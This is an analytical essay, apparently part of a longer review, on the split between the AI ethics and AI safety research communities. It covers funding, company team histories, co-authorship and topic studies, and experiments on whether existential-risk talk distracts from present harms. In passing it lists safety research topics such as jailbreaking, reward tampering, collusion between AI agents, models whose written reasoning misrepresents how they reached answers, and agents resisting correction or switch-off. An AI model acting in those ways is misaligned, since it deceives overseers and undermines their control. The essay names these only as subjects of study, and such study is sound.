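Ahmed and colleagues studied this path into the field in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asking how the community maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. They examined its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prizes.

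Ahmed and colleagues concluded that building a community and producing knowledge supported each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends her free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. At each step, she meets people with the same moral convictions and ideas about what counts as good evidence.

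Money or friendship explains some people's involvement better than a commitment to "near-term" or "long-term" priorities does. Shazeda Ahmed, interviewed in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), recalled computer science professors who took money from the FTX Future Fund to free themselves from teaching. They thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the donor's aims. Ahmed had also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

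Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study, was more critical. He told Hendrix that donors had built a "funnel" drawing scientists and policy specialists into one ideology, and that groups linked to effective altruism and longtermism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. These fellows could plausibly have crowded out others, because congressional offices have limited room for fellows. Showing that they did would require knowing who would otherwise have had those places.

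The study by Ahmed and colleagues is good evidence of how people entered AI safety, but they chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth. Their findings therefore can't show whether that community relied any less on friends, shared reading and sympathetic donors to recruit people. Jenna Burrell, the other editor, thought the label "AI ethics community" might suit her own circle of social scientists. Researchers from outside AI safety may notice habits that insiders take for granted, but they may also judge a rival community more harshly than their own.

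Campos and Schiff trace the community's culture to three overlapping movements: transhumanism, which welcomes a "post-human" future; the rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings and the website LessWrong; and effective altruism. Members valued uncomfortable truths and preferred to settle moral questions by calculation. Only a minority of people at the two pioneering institutes, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, had a background in technical AI research.

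There were no specialised university programmes, so many of the people who joined had no standard credentials, and funders had to judge them without the usual signs of competence. According to Campos and Schiff, funders paid for online courses, sometimes taken by students who lacked the normal prerequisites, and for forums where researchers could publish without formal peer review. People who already knew the community's members and vocabulary had an advantage in this system, and would have had it even if everyone had called the subject "advanced AI" from the start.

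The same history helps explain the charge of a "near-monoculture". Lazar and Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that the field's mainly technical agenda was inadequate for the questions AI raised. Their objection was about which disciplines and people set priorities. Changing "long-term" to "catastrophic" in a fellowship's rules would do little to address it if the same reviewers kept choosing people who thought like them.

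Funders can reply that a small field normally selects people for their motives. A legal-aid charity would rather train a lawyer who wants to do legal aid than a slightly better one who plans to join a bank. Because doctoral students often change topics, and its fellows were allowed to do so, Open Philanthropy thought their motivations could be more informative than their immediate research plans. When few applicants have credentials, their reasons for wanting to enter the field are also some of the only evidence available.

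This is a good reason to ask why someone wants to work on AI risk, but a weaker reason to favour one answer. A student worried about people alive today and a longtermist could do equally useful research on how to control a model. Applicants can also easily imitate a motive, especially if they have read the relevant forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a different safeguard, which is to require researchers to share their work publicly so that outsiders can challenge it. That would make a uniform community's mistakes easier to correct, but it would not make the community more varied.

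### Two kinds of team inside companies

By 2022 the division had also reached AI companies, as Kelsey Piper described that August in a *Vox* article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022). Major laboratories had AI ethics teams, and fewer had alignment teams. Piper called them "two camps" that sometimes strongly disliked each other. The ethics researchers thought alignment specialists were ignoring real problems in favour of ones that might never occur, and the alignment specialists often did not know what the ethics researchers were working on.

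A time label could encourage both attitudes, but so could separate managers and training. The team names referred to subjects or values. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of people doing ethics work on company products, found that this work went by names such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics" and "trust and safety". The teams were new and small, and relied on contractors and volunteers as well as full-time staff.

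The histories of the best-known teams at five companies show that neither camp was secure.

| Company | Team | Remit | Formed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ethical AI | Fairness and other social effects of machine learning | 2017 | Lost both leaders in 2020–21 and continued under new management |
| Google | Responsible Innovation | Checking products against the company's AI principles | About 2018 | Split up by early 2024 |
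| DeepMind | Technical safety | Safety of increasingly capable systems | By 2016 | Joined a larger safety organisation in 2024 |
| DeepMind | Ethics & Society | Fairness, privacy, economic effects and governance | 2017 | Ethics research continued inside the company |
| Microsoft | Ethics and Society | Applying responsible-AI principles to product design | By 2020 | Cut to seven people in 2022 and closed in 2023 |
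| Meta | Responsible Innovation | Anticipating harm from new products | By 2021 | Disbanded in 2022 |
| Meta | Responsible AI | Fairness and other problems in AI systems | About 2019 | Broken up in 2023, with most staff moved to generative AI |
| OpenAI | Superalignment | Control of systems much smarter than people | 2023 | Dissolved in 2024 |
| OpenAI | AGI Readiness | Preparing the company and the world for AGI | By 2024 | Dissolved in 2024 |
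| OpenAI | Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting the company's mission | 2024 | Disbanded in 2026 |

Commercial pressure is a likely cause of several of these changes. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020. When the company cut it to seven in October 2022, an executive told staff that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly, according to a recording obtained by the newsletter *Platformer*. Microsoft closed the team the following March while laying off 10,000 people across the company, but it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

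OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Commercial priorities may not fully explain the breakup, since Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

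OpenAI's Superalignment team also shows how poorly the "near-term" and "long-term" labels described company work. The team worked on controlling superintelligence, the standard example of a long-term problem, but OpenAI gave it four years to solve the main technical difficulties because it thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

If managers had simply preferred long-term work to near-term work, OpenAI's safety teams should have fared better. A weaker version of that explanation may still hold, because the ethics teams suffered most of their losses in 2022 and 2023, while OpenAI's safety teams suffered theirs from 2024 onwards. Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 that major companies were apparently investing heavily in AI safety while cutting trust and safety teams. But those cuts are an uncertain measure of cuts to AI ethics work. Many trust and safety employees deal with matters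 such as abuse on social media, and *Minimum Viable Ethics* points out that many of them do not work on AI ethics at all.

Breaking up a team does not always end its work. Meta said that most members of its Responsible AI team would continue to support responsible development from their new posts. Working closer to the product may have given them more influence over it, or made them less free to object to it. Google DeepMind combined near-term and long-term work in the AI Safety and Alignment organisation it formed in February 2024. Its immediate tasks included protecting children and preventing models from amplifying bias, and it also had a team working on AGI safety.

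*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists, found that automated and quantitative ethics work had gained some legitimacy, while work based on lived experience had not. An engineer can add a fairness score to a company's existing tests much more easily than interviews with people a system has harmed. Both kinds of work would count as near-term, so the label can't explain why a company might hire for one and not the other.

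### Evidence that would isolate the label

No known study isolates the effect of time labels on hiring. The transfer to BlueDot is a poor test because the rules on degrees, countries and full-time work changed along with the wording. Open Philanthropy's change from "long-term" to "catastrophic" in its doctoral fellowship would be a better test if the other rules stayed the same, but a researcher would need the rejected applications and the reviewers' scores from before and after the change.

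A funder could run a better test when it next opens a fellowship. Suppose it advertises to 4,000 students, and a randomly chosen half see the phrase "long-term effects of AI" while the rest see "severe effects of AI". If 60 students apply from the first group and 90 from the second, and most of the difference comes from students who study fairness, the "long-term" label is deterring those students. The funder could also have reviewers score the same proposals with and without phrases such as "long-term future", to find out whether such wording raises scores.

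Companies would need to release different records, showing how many posts and how much computing power each team had before and after a reorganisation, where its staff went, and what reasons managers gave at the time. If ethics posts became safety posts within a fixed budget, that would show that safety work had crowded out ethics work. Attributing this to the label would also require records showing that managers treated the ethics work as less important because they thought of it as near-term.

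## Publication and co-authorship studies of the two communities

Two pairs of researchers have used publications to measure how far apart the AI ethics and AI safety communities are. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped co-authorships, while Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh compared the topics of the two fields' papers.

### How Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and people

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected every paper they could find from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, a total of 102,329. Four of the conferences cover general AI or machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They listed 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and 102 ethics keywords, such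 as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". A language model then read the title and abstract of each paper that matched a keyword and judged whether its main subject was safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

They added the language model because the keywords let in too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers sorted by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model did much better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

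Keywords still determined how each paper was classified. A paper's score was the share of its keyword matches that were for safety, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. Papers that scored 1 counted as "pure" safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. Only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly between pure safety and pure ethics.

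Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers together. They excluded people with only one paper from the author network, which left 4,564 authors. Of these, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed, meaning that their papers used the vocabulary of both fields.

That is partly because the vocabulary overlaps. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on how banks should explain loan refusals could be placed on either side, or in the middle, depending on which terms it uses.

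### What the 83.1% measures

The main result is a homophily of 83.1%, where homophily means the share of collaborations that join people of the same group. For safety researchers alone the figure is 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. An overall figure higher than both of its parts looks like a mistake, but it isn't one. A collaboration between the two groups lowers both groups' own figures, yet it counts only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, the two group figures imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

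| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 277 ÷ (277 + 100) | 73.5% |
| Ethics | 214 ÷ (214 + 100) | 68.2% |
| Overall | (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) | 83.1% |

The numbers fit only if every collaboration in the calculation is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. Mixed authors are half the network, but the calculation has no separate category for them, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or classified each one as safety or ethics.

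Roytburg and Miller are much more likely to have assigned mixed authors to a side than to have left them out. Two people who write a paper together both inherit its keywords, so if it contains a safety keyword, neither can be a pure ethics author, and vice versa. On the scoring that Roytburg and Miller describe, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore never have written a paper together, and a network without mixed authors would have a homophily of 100%. The collaborations across the divide must involve people whom their own table classes as mixed. Roytburg and Miller explain the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be right if the count includes mixed authors.

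The shared keywords also raise the figure, because each joint paper helps set the labels of all its authors. Co-authors will therefore tend to get the same label even if nobody cares which field a partner comes from. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with two kinds of random network, one with the labels shuffled among authors and one with the connections rewired, and found significantly higher homophily in the real network than in either. But shuffling the labels also removes the similarity that joint papers create, so this test can't distinguish that similarity from a preference for working within one's own field. A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

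Their second network connects papers instead of people, linking two papers if they share an author. This avoids the problem because a paper's label comes from its own words. Homophily is 71.2%, and the same arithmetic suggests that random connections would give about 52%. The gap of 19 points is good evidence of separation, but it mainly shows that someone who writes one paper on fairness will probably write the next one on fairness too.

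### Short paths and well-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate two people. A co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. The table shows the share of pairs within a given number of steps of each other.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
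| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The difference is statistically significant, and Roytburg and Miller take it as confirmation of a "schism". But the figure is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, so a low figure does not by itself show a schism between the two communities.

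A more likely reason is that people in ethics write in smaller teams, which create fewer co-authorship paths. The full data set has slightly more pure ethics papers than pure safety papers, but 25% fewer pure ethics authors than pure safety authors. By seven steps, cross-group pairs are only one percentage point behind the average for pairs within a group, a gap that is not significant.

The random benchmark of 21.5% may also be too high. The average of the three five-step figures, weighted by the numbers of pure authors, is about 18.6%. The shuffled networks probably reached 21.5% because they also included mixed authors, who seem to be better connected than pure authors. With a benchmark of 18.6%, the shortfall would be 1.7 points instead of 4.6.

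Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors, some 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the ethics and safety communities. When they shuffled the ethics and safety labels, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the shortest paths between the two groups. Contact between the fields therefore seems to depend on a few dozen people mostly because of the shape of the whole network, in which a few very prolific authors connect everyone else. Only about five percentage points of the concentration relate to the division between ethics and safety.

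When Roytburg and Miller deleted the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths carried by the top 1% fell to zero, but it also fell to zero with shuffled labels. The change in homophily is more informative. It rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they deleted 400 authors, so the busiest collaborators accounted for a disproportionate share of the links between the two fields.

AI safety's internal connections also seem to depend on a few people. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary analysis by social science PhD students of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, found that a small number of researchers with several affiliations held the field's network together.

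These results don't show whether the communities were moving apart. The published version of *Mind the Gap!* shows that the number of papers in the data rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but Roytburg and Miller combined all the years into one network. The 83.1% homophily is therefore consistent with either a widening or a closing gap.

### Which problems each field studies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics papers are everything published since 2018 at two conferences, FAccT (942 papers) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (833). Safety has no equivalent conference, so they started with a collection of mostly peer-reviewed safety papers they had assembled earlier and added work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

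They then built lists of the risks and remedies that each field discusses, with 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of the researchers read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three entries from its own field's lists, then up to three from the combined lists. Nobody repeated this coding independently, so it reflects one person's judgement.

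| | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Almost only in ethics | Lack of any way to challenge an automated decision, data collection without consent, management of workers by algorithm, unequal environmental costs |
| Almost only in safety | Agents that try dangerous actions while learning, tampering with rewards, AI that improves itself, collusion between AI agents, models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer |
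| Both | Opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, changes between training data and real use, malicious use |

The two communities often ask different questions about the same subject. In studying opaque models, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a person can understand a decision and do something about it, while safety researchers look inside the model for the mechanism that produced it. When the data change after training, ethics researchers worry that a fair system will become unfair, and safety researchers worry that a reliable one will fail.

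The clearest overlap was in remedies, as both fields work on how to find out what people value and build machines that act accordingly. Safety researchers usually infer people's values from demonstrations or from human ratings of a model's answers. Ethics researchers have developed their own ways of eliciting values and pay more attention to how values differ between people.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the text of ethics and safety papers had become more similar. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers, and averaged the similarity between the two fields' papers for each year. The texts have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may explain part of the trend. If people in both fields use the same few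 models to polish their abstracts, the abstracts will sound more alike whatever the research is about.

The earlier collection of safety papers ended in November 2023, so most later safety papers probably come from the chosen laboratories and individuals, who publish a great deal about language models. An increase in similarity around then might also partly reflect this change of source. Comparing only papers from laboratories that appear in every year would show how much of the trend remains.

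### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which people in one field can treat the other:

- **Radical confrontation:** trying to discredit it.
- **Disengagement:** not dealing with its arguments at all.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** working alongside it, perhaps at the same conference, without discussing the disagreements.
- **Critical bridging:** stating the disagreements openly and working together on shared problems anyway.

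To count them, they had a language model read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combined the two fields' concerns). They treated a score of 1 or 2 as low.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
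| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The 95.4% disengagement rate is striking but hard to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal", but their scores can't be used to tell researchers who refuse to discuss a topic from those who have no reason to. For example, someone measuring racial bias in mortgage decisions doesn't need to mention machines that resist being switched off. Most papers in most fields probably ignore neighbouring fields, so it would help to compare this rate with the rate for another pair, such as databases and computer security.

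The small categories are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first put in the three rare modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model classified as disengaged. If the model was wrong about 1% of that category, the rare modes would gain 34 papers, an increase of a fifth.

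Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's position outright, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed AI systems often lack. But safety papers did not engage much more deeply overall. About 40% of them mentioned ethics, while 25% of ethics papers mentioned safety, and most of those mentions were superficial.

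When people in the two fields engaged with each other, they mostly discussed values. Moral reasoning was a subject of 31% of the bridging papers but only 10% of the disengaged ones. Making models robust to attack was a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers, but of none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones. A technical method that would help both fields is therefore likely to come from a paper that doesn't mention this shared benefit.

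### How much safety research concerns ordinary failures

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started from the papers collected for their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which tested the common belief that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. For that review, they searched two large academic databases, traced further papers through the citations of 11 influential ones, and screened nearly 2,800 results down to 383.

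The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data that cause errors. The next largest dealt with the difficulty of monitoring opaque systems. Existential risk came up in the smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", which also included mathematical work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared most of this research to safety engineering in aviation or nuclear power. They suggested that dividing problems into near-term and long-term "may oversimplify" the field, because ideas such as robustness to attack apply over every time horizon.

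However, the search terms made this result likely. A paper could qualify by containing a word beginning with "robust", and machine learning has a huge, old literature on robustness to noisy data. The review also left out the online forums where much of the AI safety community publishes, and included preprints only if they turned up through citations. Many of the 383 papers are presumably by engineers who never considered themselves part of that community.

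So the review is good evidence about safety as a subject but poor evidence about the AI safety community. Calling all AI safety research "long-term" is wrong for most of these papers, though the label would be accurate in a call for proposals on AGI.

It also matters for Roytburg and Miller's results. Their safety keywords include "out-of-distribution", "testing" and "validation", and they took no papers from preprint servers or forums. These same engineers may therefore make up a large part of their safety group. If so, the 83.1% is better evidence that robustness and fairness specialists have different jobs than that two communities are quarrelling.

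### Separate people, converging topics

One research team found a deep division between the two communities in co-authorship, while the other found that their abstracts were growing more similar. These findings can both be true, because the communities can write about increasingly similar topics without working together more.

For example, once language models were in wide use, researchers in both fields had reason to study them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that work on jailbreaking and poisoned training data, long familiar in safety, now appears at ethics conferences too. A team of social scientists and a team at a safety laboratory could both study how people misuse the same chatbot and write very similar abstracts without ever meeting. Their papers would increase the similarity between the fields without reducing homophily in co-authorship.

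This combination would be wasteful if the teams were duplicating each other's work, but neither study can show whether they are. Roytburg and Miller deliberately used co-authorship instead of citations, so they would miss a safety researcher who reads every fairness paper but works with none of the people who wrote them. Finding duplication would require tracing particular methods to see whether one field had reinvented what the other had already published.

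### Other causes of the separation

Neither pair of researchers measured time labels. Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists contain no words about time, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned papers to a field by source. They suggested that the divide is often a proxy for the tension between present harms and long-term risks, but listed this as an open question.

Several other causes could produce the same patterns, including separate conferences. FAccT and the conference on AI, ethics and society supplied 21% of Roytburg and Miller's final set, and people often find co-authors at the events they attend. Roytburg and Miller attribute the patterns to separate conferences, sources of funding and university departments, but they did not test any of these. They could test the effect of conferences quite easily by calculating homophily for NeurIPS alone, which people from both fields attend. If homophily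 stayed near 83%, separate conferences would explain little of it.

Differences in discipline and method are another possible reason the two communities rarely write together. A sociologist who interviews warehouse workers and an engineer who proves limits on a robot's errors have little to write together, whatever they think about the future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that some of the tension may come from these different backgrounds rather than from moral disagreement. Politics may also contribute, since people who consider the other side a distraction or a tool of the technology industry will avoid working with it. Fieldwork on the safety community's culture suggests that friendship and shared convictions matter too. Funding could reinforce all of these factors, but neither study recorded who paid for the papers.

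### How to test the label

Both teams have put their data online, so a test could begin by coding the abstracts for time labels such as "near-term harms" or "long-term risks". A simple word search would also pick up unrelated machine learning terms, such as "long short-term memory", a type of neural network, and "long-term dependencies", which are connections between distant parts of a text. Human coders would have to exclude these terms and record which meaning of "long-term" each author intended.

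The next step would be to compare each researcher's co-authors before and after the researcher started using the label. Suppose 300 researchers start calling their work "long-term", and the share of their new co-authors who come from the other field falls from 12% to 7%. Among 300 others who never use the term but have similar topics, training and conferences, the share falls from 12% to 10%. The label could then account for at most the extra three-point fall.

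Even that might claim too much, because people may adopt the term after deciding to join the AI safety community, and would have lost touch with ethics researchers anyway. A change the researchers did not choose, such as Open Philanthropy's rewording of its fellowship rules, would provide more convincing evidence. The data would also have to begin before 2015, because the earliest papers in Roytburg and Miller's data date from 2020, when many people in the network had already chosen a side.

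## Surveys and experiments on competition for attention

Attention leaves few countable records, unlike grants, jobs and papers, yet the most common complaint about advanced-AI risk work is that it distracts people from the harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of this complaint from the press. In June 2023, for example, Timnit Gebru described warnings about existential risk as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. The same month, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in the scholarly reply *Big bang, low bar*.

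### The distraction argument

Those who say extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms argue that legislators, journalists and readers can follow only a few problems at a time, and that human extinction makes a better story than a faulty benefits system. They also argue that companies gain, because rules for machines that don't exist yet cost them nothing now. Executives who warn about their own products look responsible, and governments ask them for advice. The *Nature* editors added that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to build them.

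AlgorithmWatch's position paper makes this argument in more detail. Loi and colleagues argue that companies have nothing to lose from warnings about superintelligence, because either AI remains controllable and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. As an example of access to lawmakers, they note that Open Philanthropy's technology fellowship placed Max Katz in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that a funder worried about advanced AI helped staff an important office, but it doesn't show what Katz advised or whether Heinrich neglected anything as a result.

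Loi and colleagues also object to longtermist arithmetic. They argue that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, no present harm can ever outweigh it, so discussion between the two sides is pointless. This is a fair objection to anyone who reasons that way, but not to people who fear advanced AI for the sake of those now alive, because they are counting a finite number of people.

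AlgorithmWatch wants institutions that can hold companies to account now and cope with whatever comes later. It develops methods for assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights and investigates data centres and election misinformation.

Some people make the opposite complaint, that attention to present harms leads to neglect of the most severe risks. *Big bang, low bar* argues that society should take even an unlikely disaster seriously if it would be bad enough, and criticises those who want to push the subject aside. By that reasoning, taking *Nature*'s advice would also have a drawback. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, rejected the choice between present harms and future risks, and argued that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

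### Breaking the argument into premises

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, rewrote the distraction argument as a set of premises. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

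Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, as tobacco and energy executives have long been, though the latter usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline.

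Their best example from legislation is California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. Talk of catastrophe had therefore led to a bill that threatened companies' interests. Some executives have also objected to such talk. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday at Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety.

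Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, although they accepted that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased and toxic text from training data might do little to reduce existential risk. Their analysis shows that critics have not established a causal effect, but a handful of news stories is too little evidence to rule one out. Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another has to be tested, and the answer could differ for newspaper readers, researchers and senators.

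### What headlines did to 10,800 people

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three online experiments in 2024: one with 3,000 Americans in February, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and one with 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

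Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Everyone then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

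The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Testing that many would make some results look significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values account for this. A result with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 is usually treated as more than chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
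| Capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

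Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings of immediate harm also rose in six of the seven estimates, when they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right about ordinary readers. Only one of those increases was significant after adjustment, so the evidence that worry about one risk increases worry about the other is weak.

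The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which only just missed significance and did not recur in the third experiment. Based on the unadjusted p-value there (0.45), the true effect in that experiment was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the earlier one but not a small fall. The two estimates also differ by more than would usually be expected by chance. The experiments differed in two ways that could have mattered. People in the second rated one randomly chosen statement for each type of outcome, while those in the third rated all of them, and the second, unlike the third, included Britons.

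People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although a catastrophe for humanity should have more impact than a biased algorithm. They may have rated both near the top of the scale, or not taken the catastrophe seriously enough to imagine it.

Ratings are also a weak test of competition, since someone can raise the score for extinction without lowering the score for bias. In their first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank the outcomes, and in the second they asked about support for AI policies. Ranking is closer to a funder's choice, because one risk can move up only if another moves down. But their published test of the distraction argument relies on the ratings.

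In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said when the study came out that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind over a year earlier. He distinguished individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi measured, from the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the argument was wrong about both.

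Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, which is very different from three years of news coverage. They answered immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. The headlines differed in severity and certainty as well as time, so even a large effect would not have shown that the label "long-term" caused it. Testing that would require people to read about the same risk with and without the label.

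### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Changes in real attention over months are harder to explain but closer to what critics had in mind. For evidence of such changes, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 check by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance. Grunewald looked at whether interest in present harms fell after interest in existential risk jumped that spring. The jump followed the letter calling for a pause in AI training, Hinton's departure from Google and a statement on extinction signed by the heads of leading AI companies.

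Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how much interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. The topics were present harms, such as algorithmic bias, and well-known people and organisations in AI ethics. For ten of them, the estimated effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise with interest in existential risk, while searches for copyright seemed to fall and those for "AI ethics" seemed to fall slightly.

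This method works only if nothing else affected both sets of searches, which is doubtful. GPT-4 came out eight days before the pause letter, and lawsuits over training data proceeded independently of it. The results are therefore weak evidence against a large general effect and of little use in assessing small ones.

Grunewald found the same pattern in other indicators. Prominent critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring, and the Ford Foundation renewed its support for Gebru's institute that August. President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's summit the next month is the best evidence for the other side, since three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects linked to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to bias and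 misinformation. That division of work is reasonable if ministers give those processes comparable attention, but prime ministers and company chiefs attended the summit.

### What researchers and the public put first

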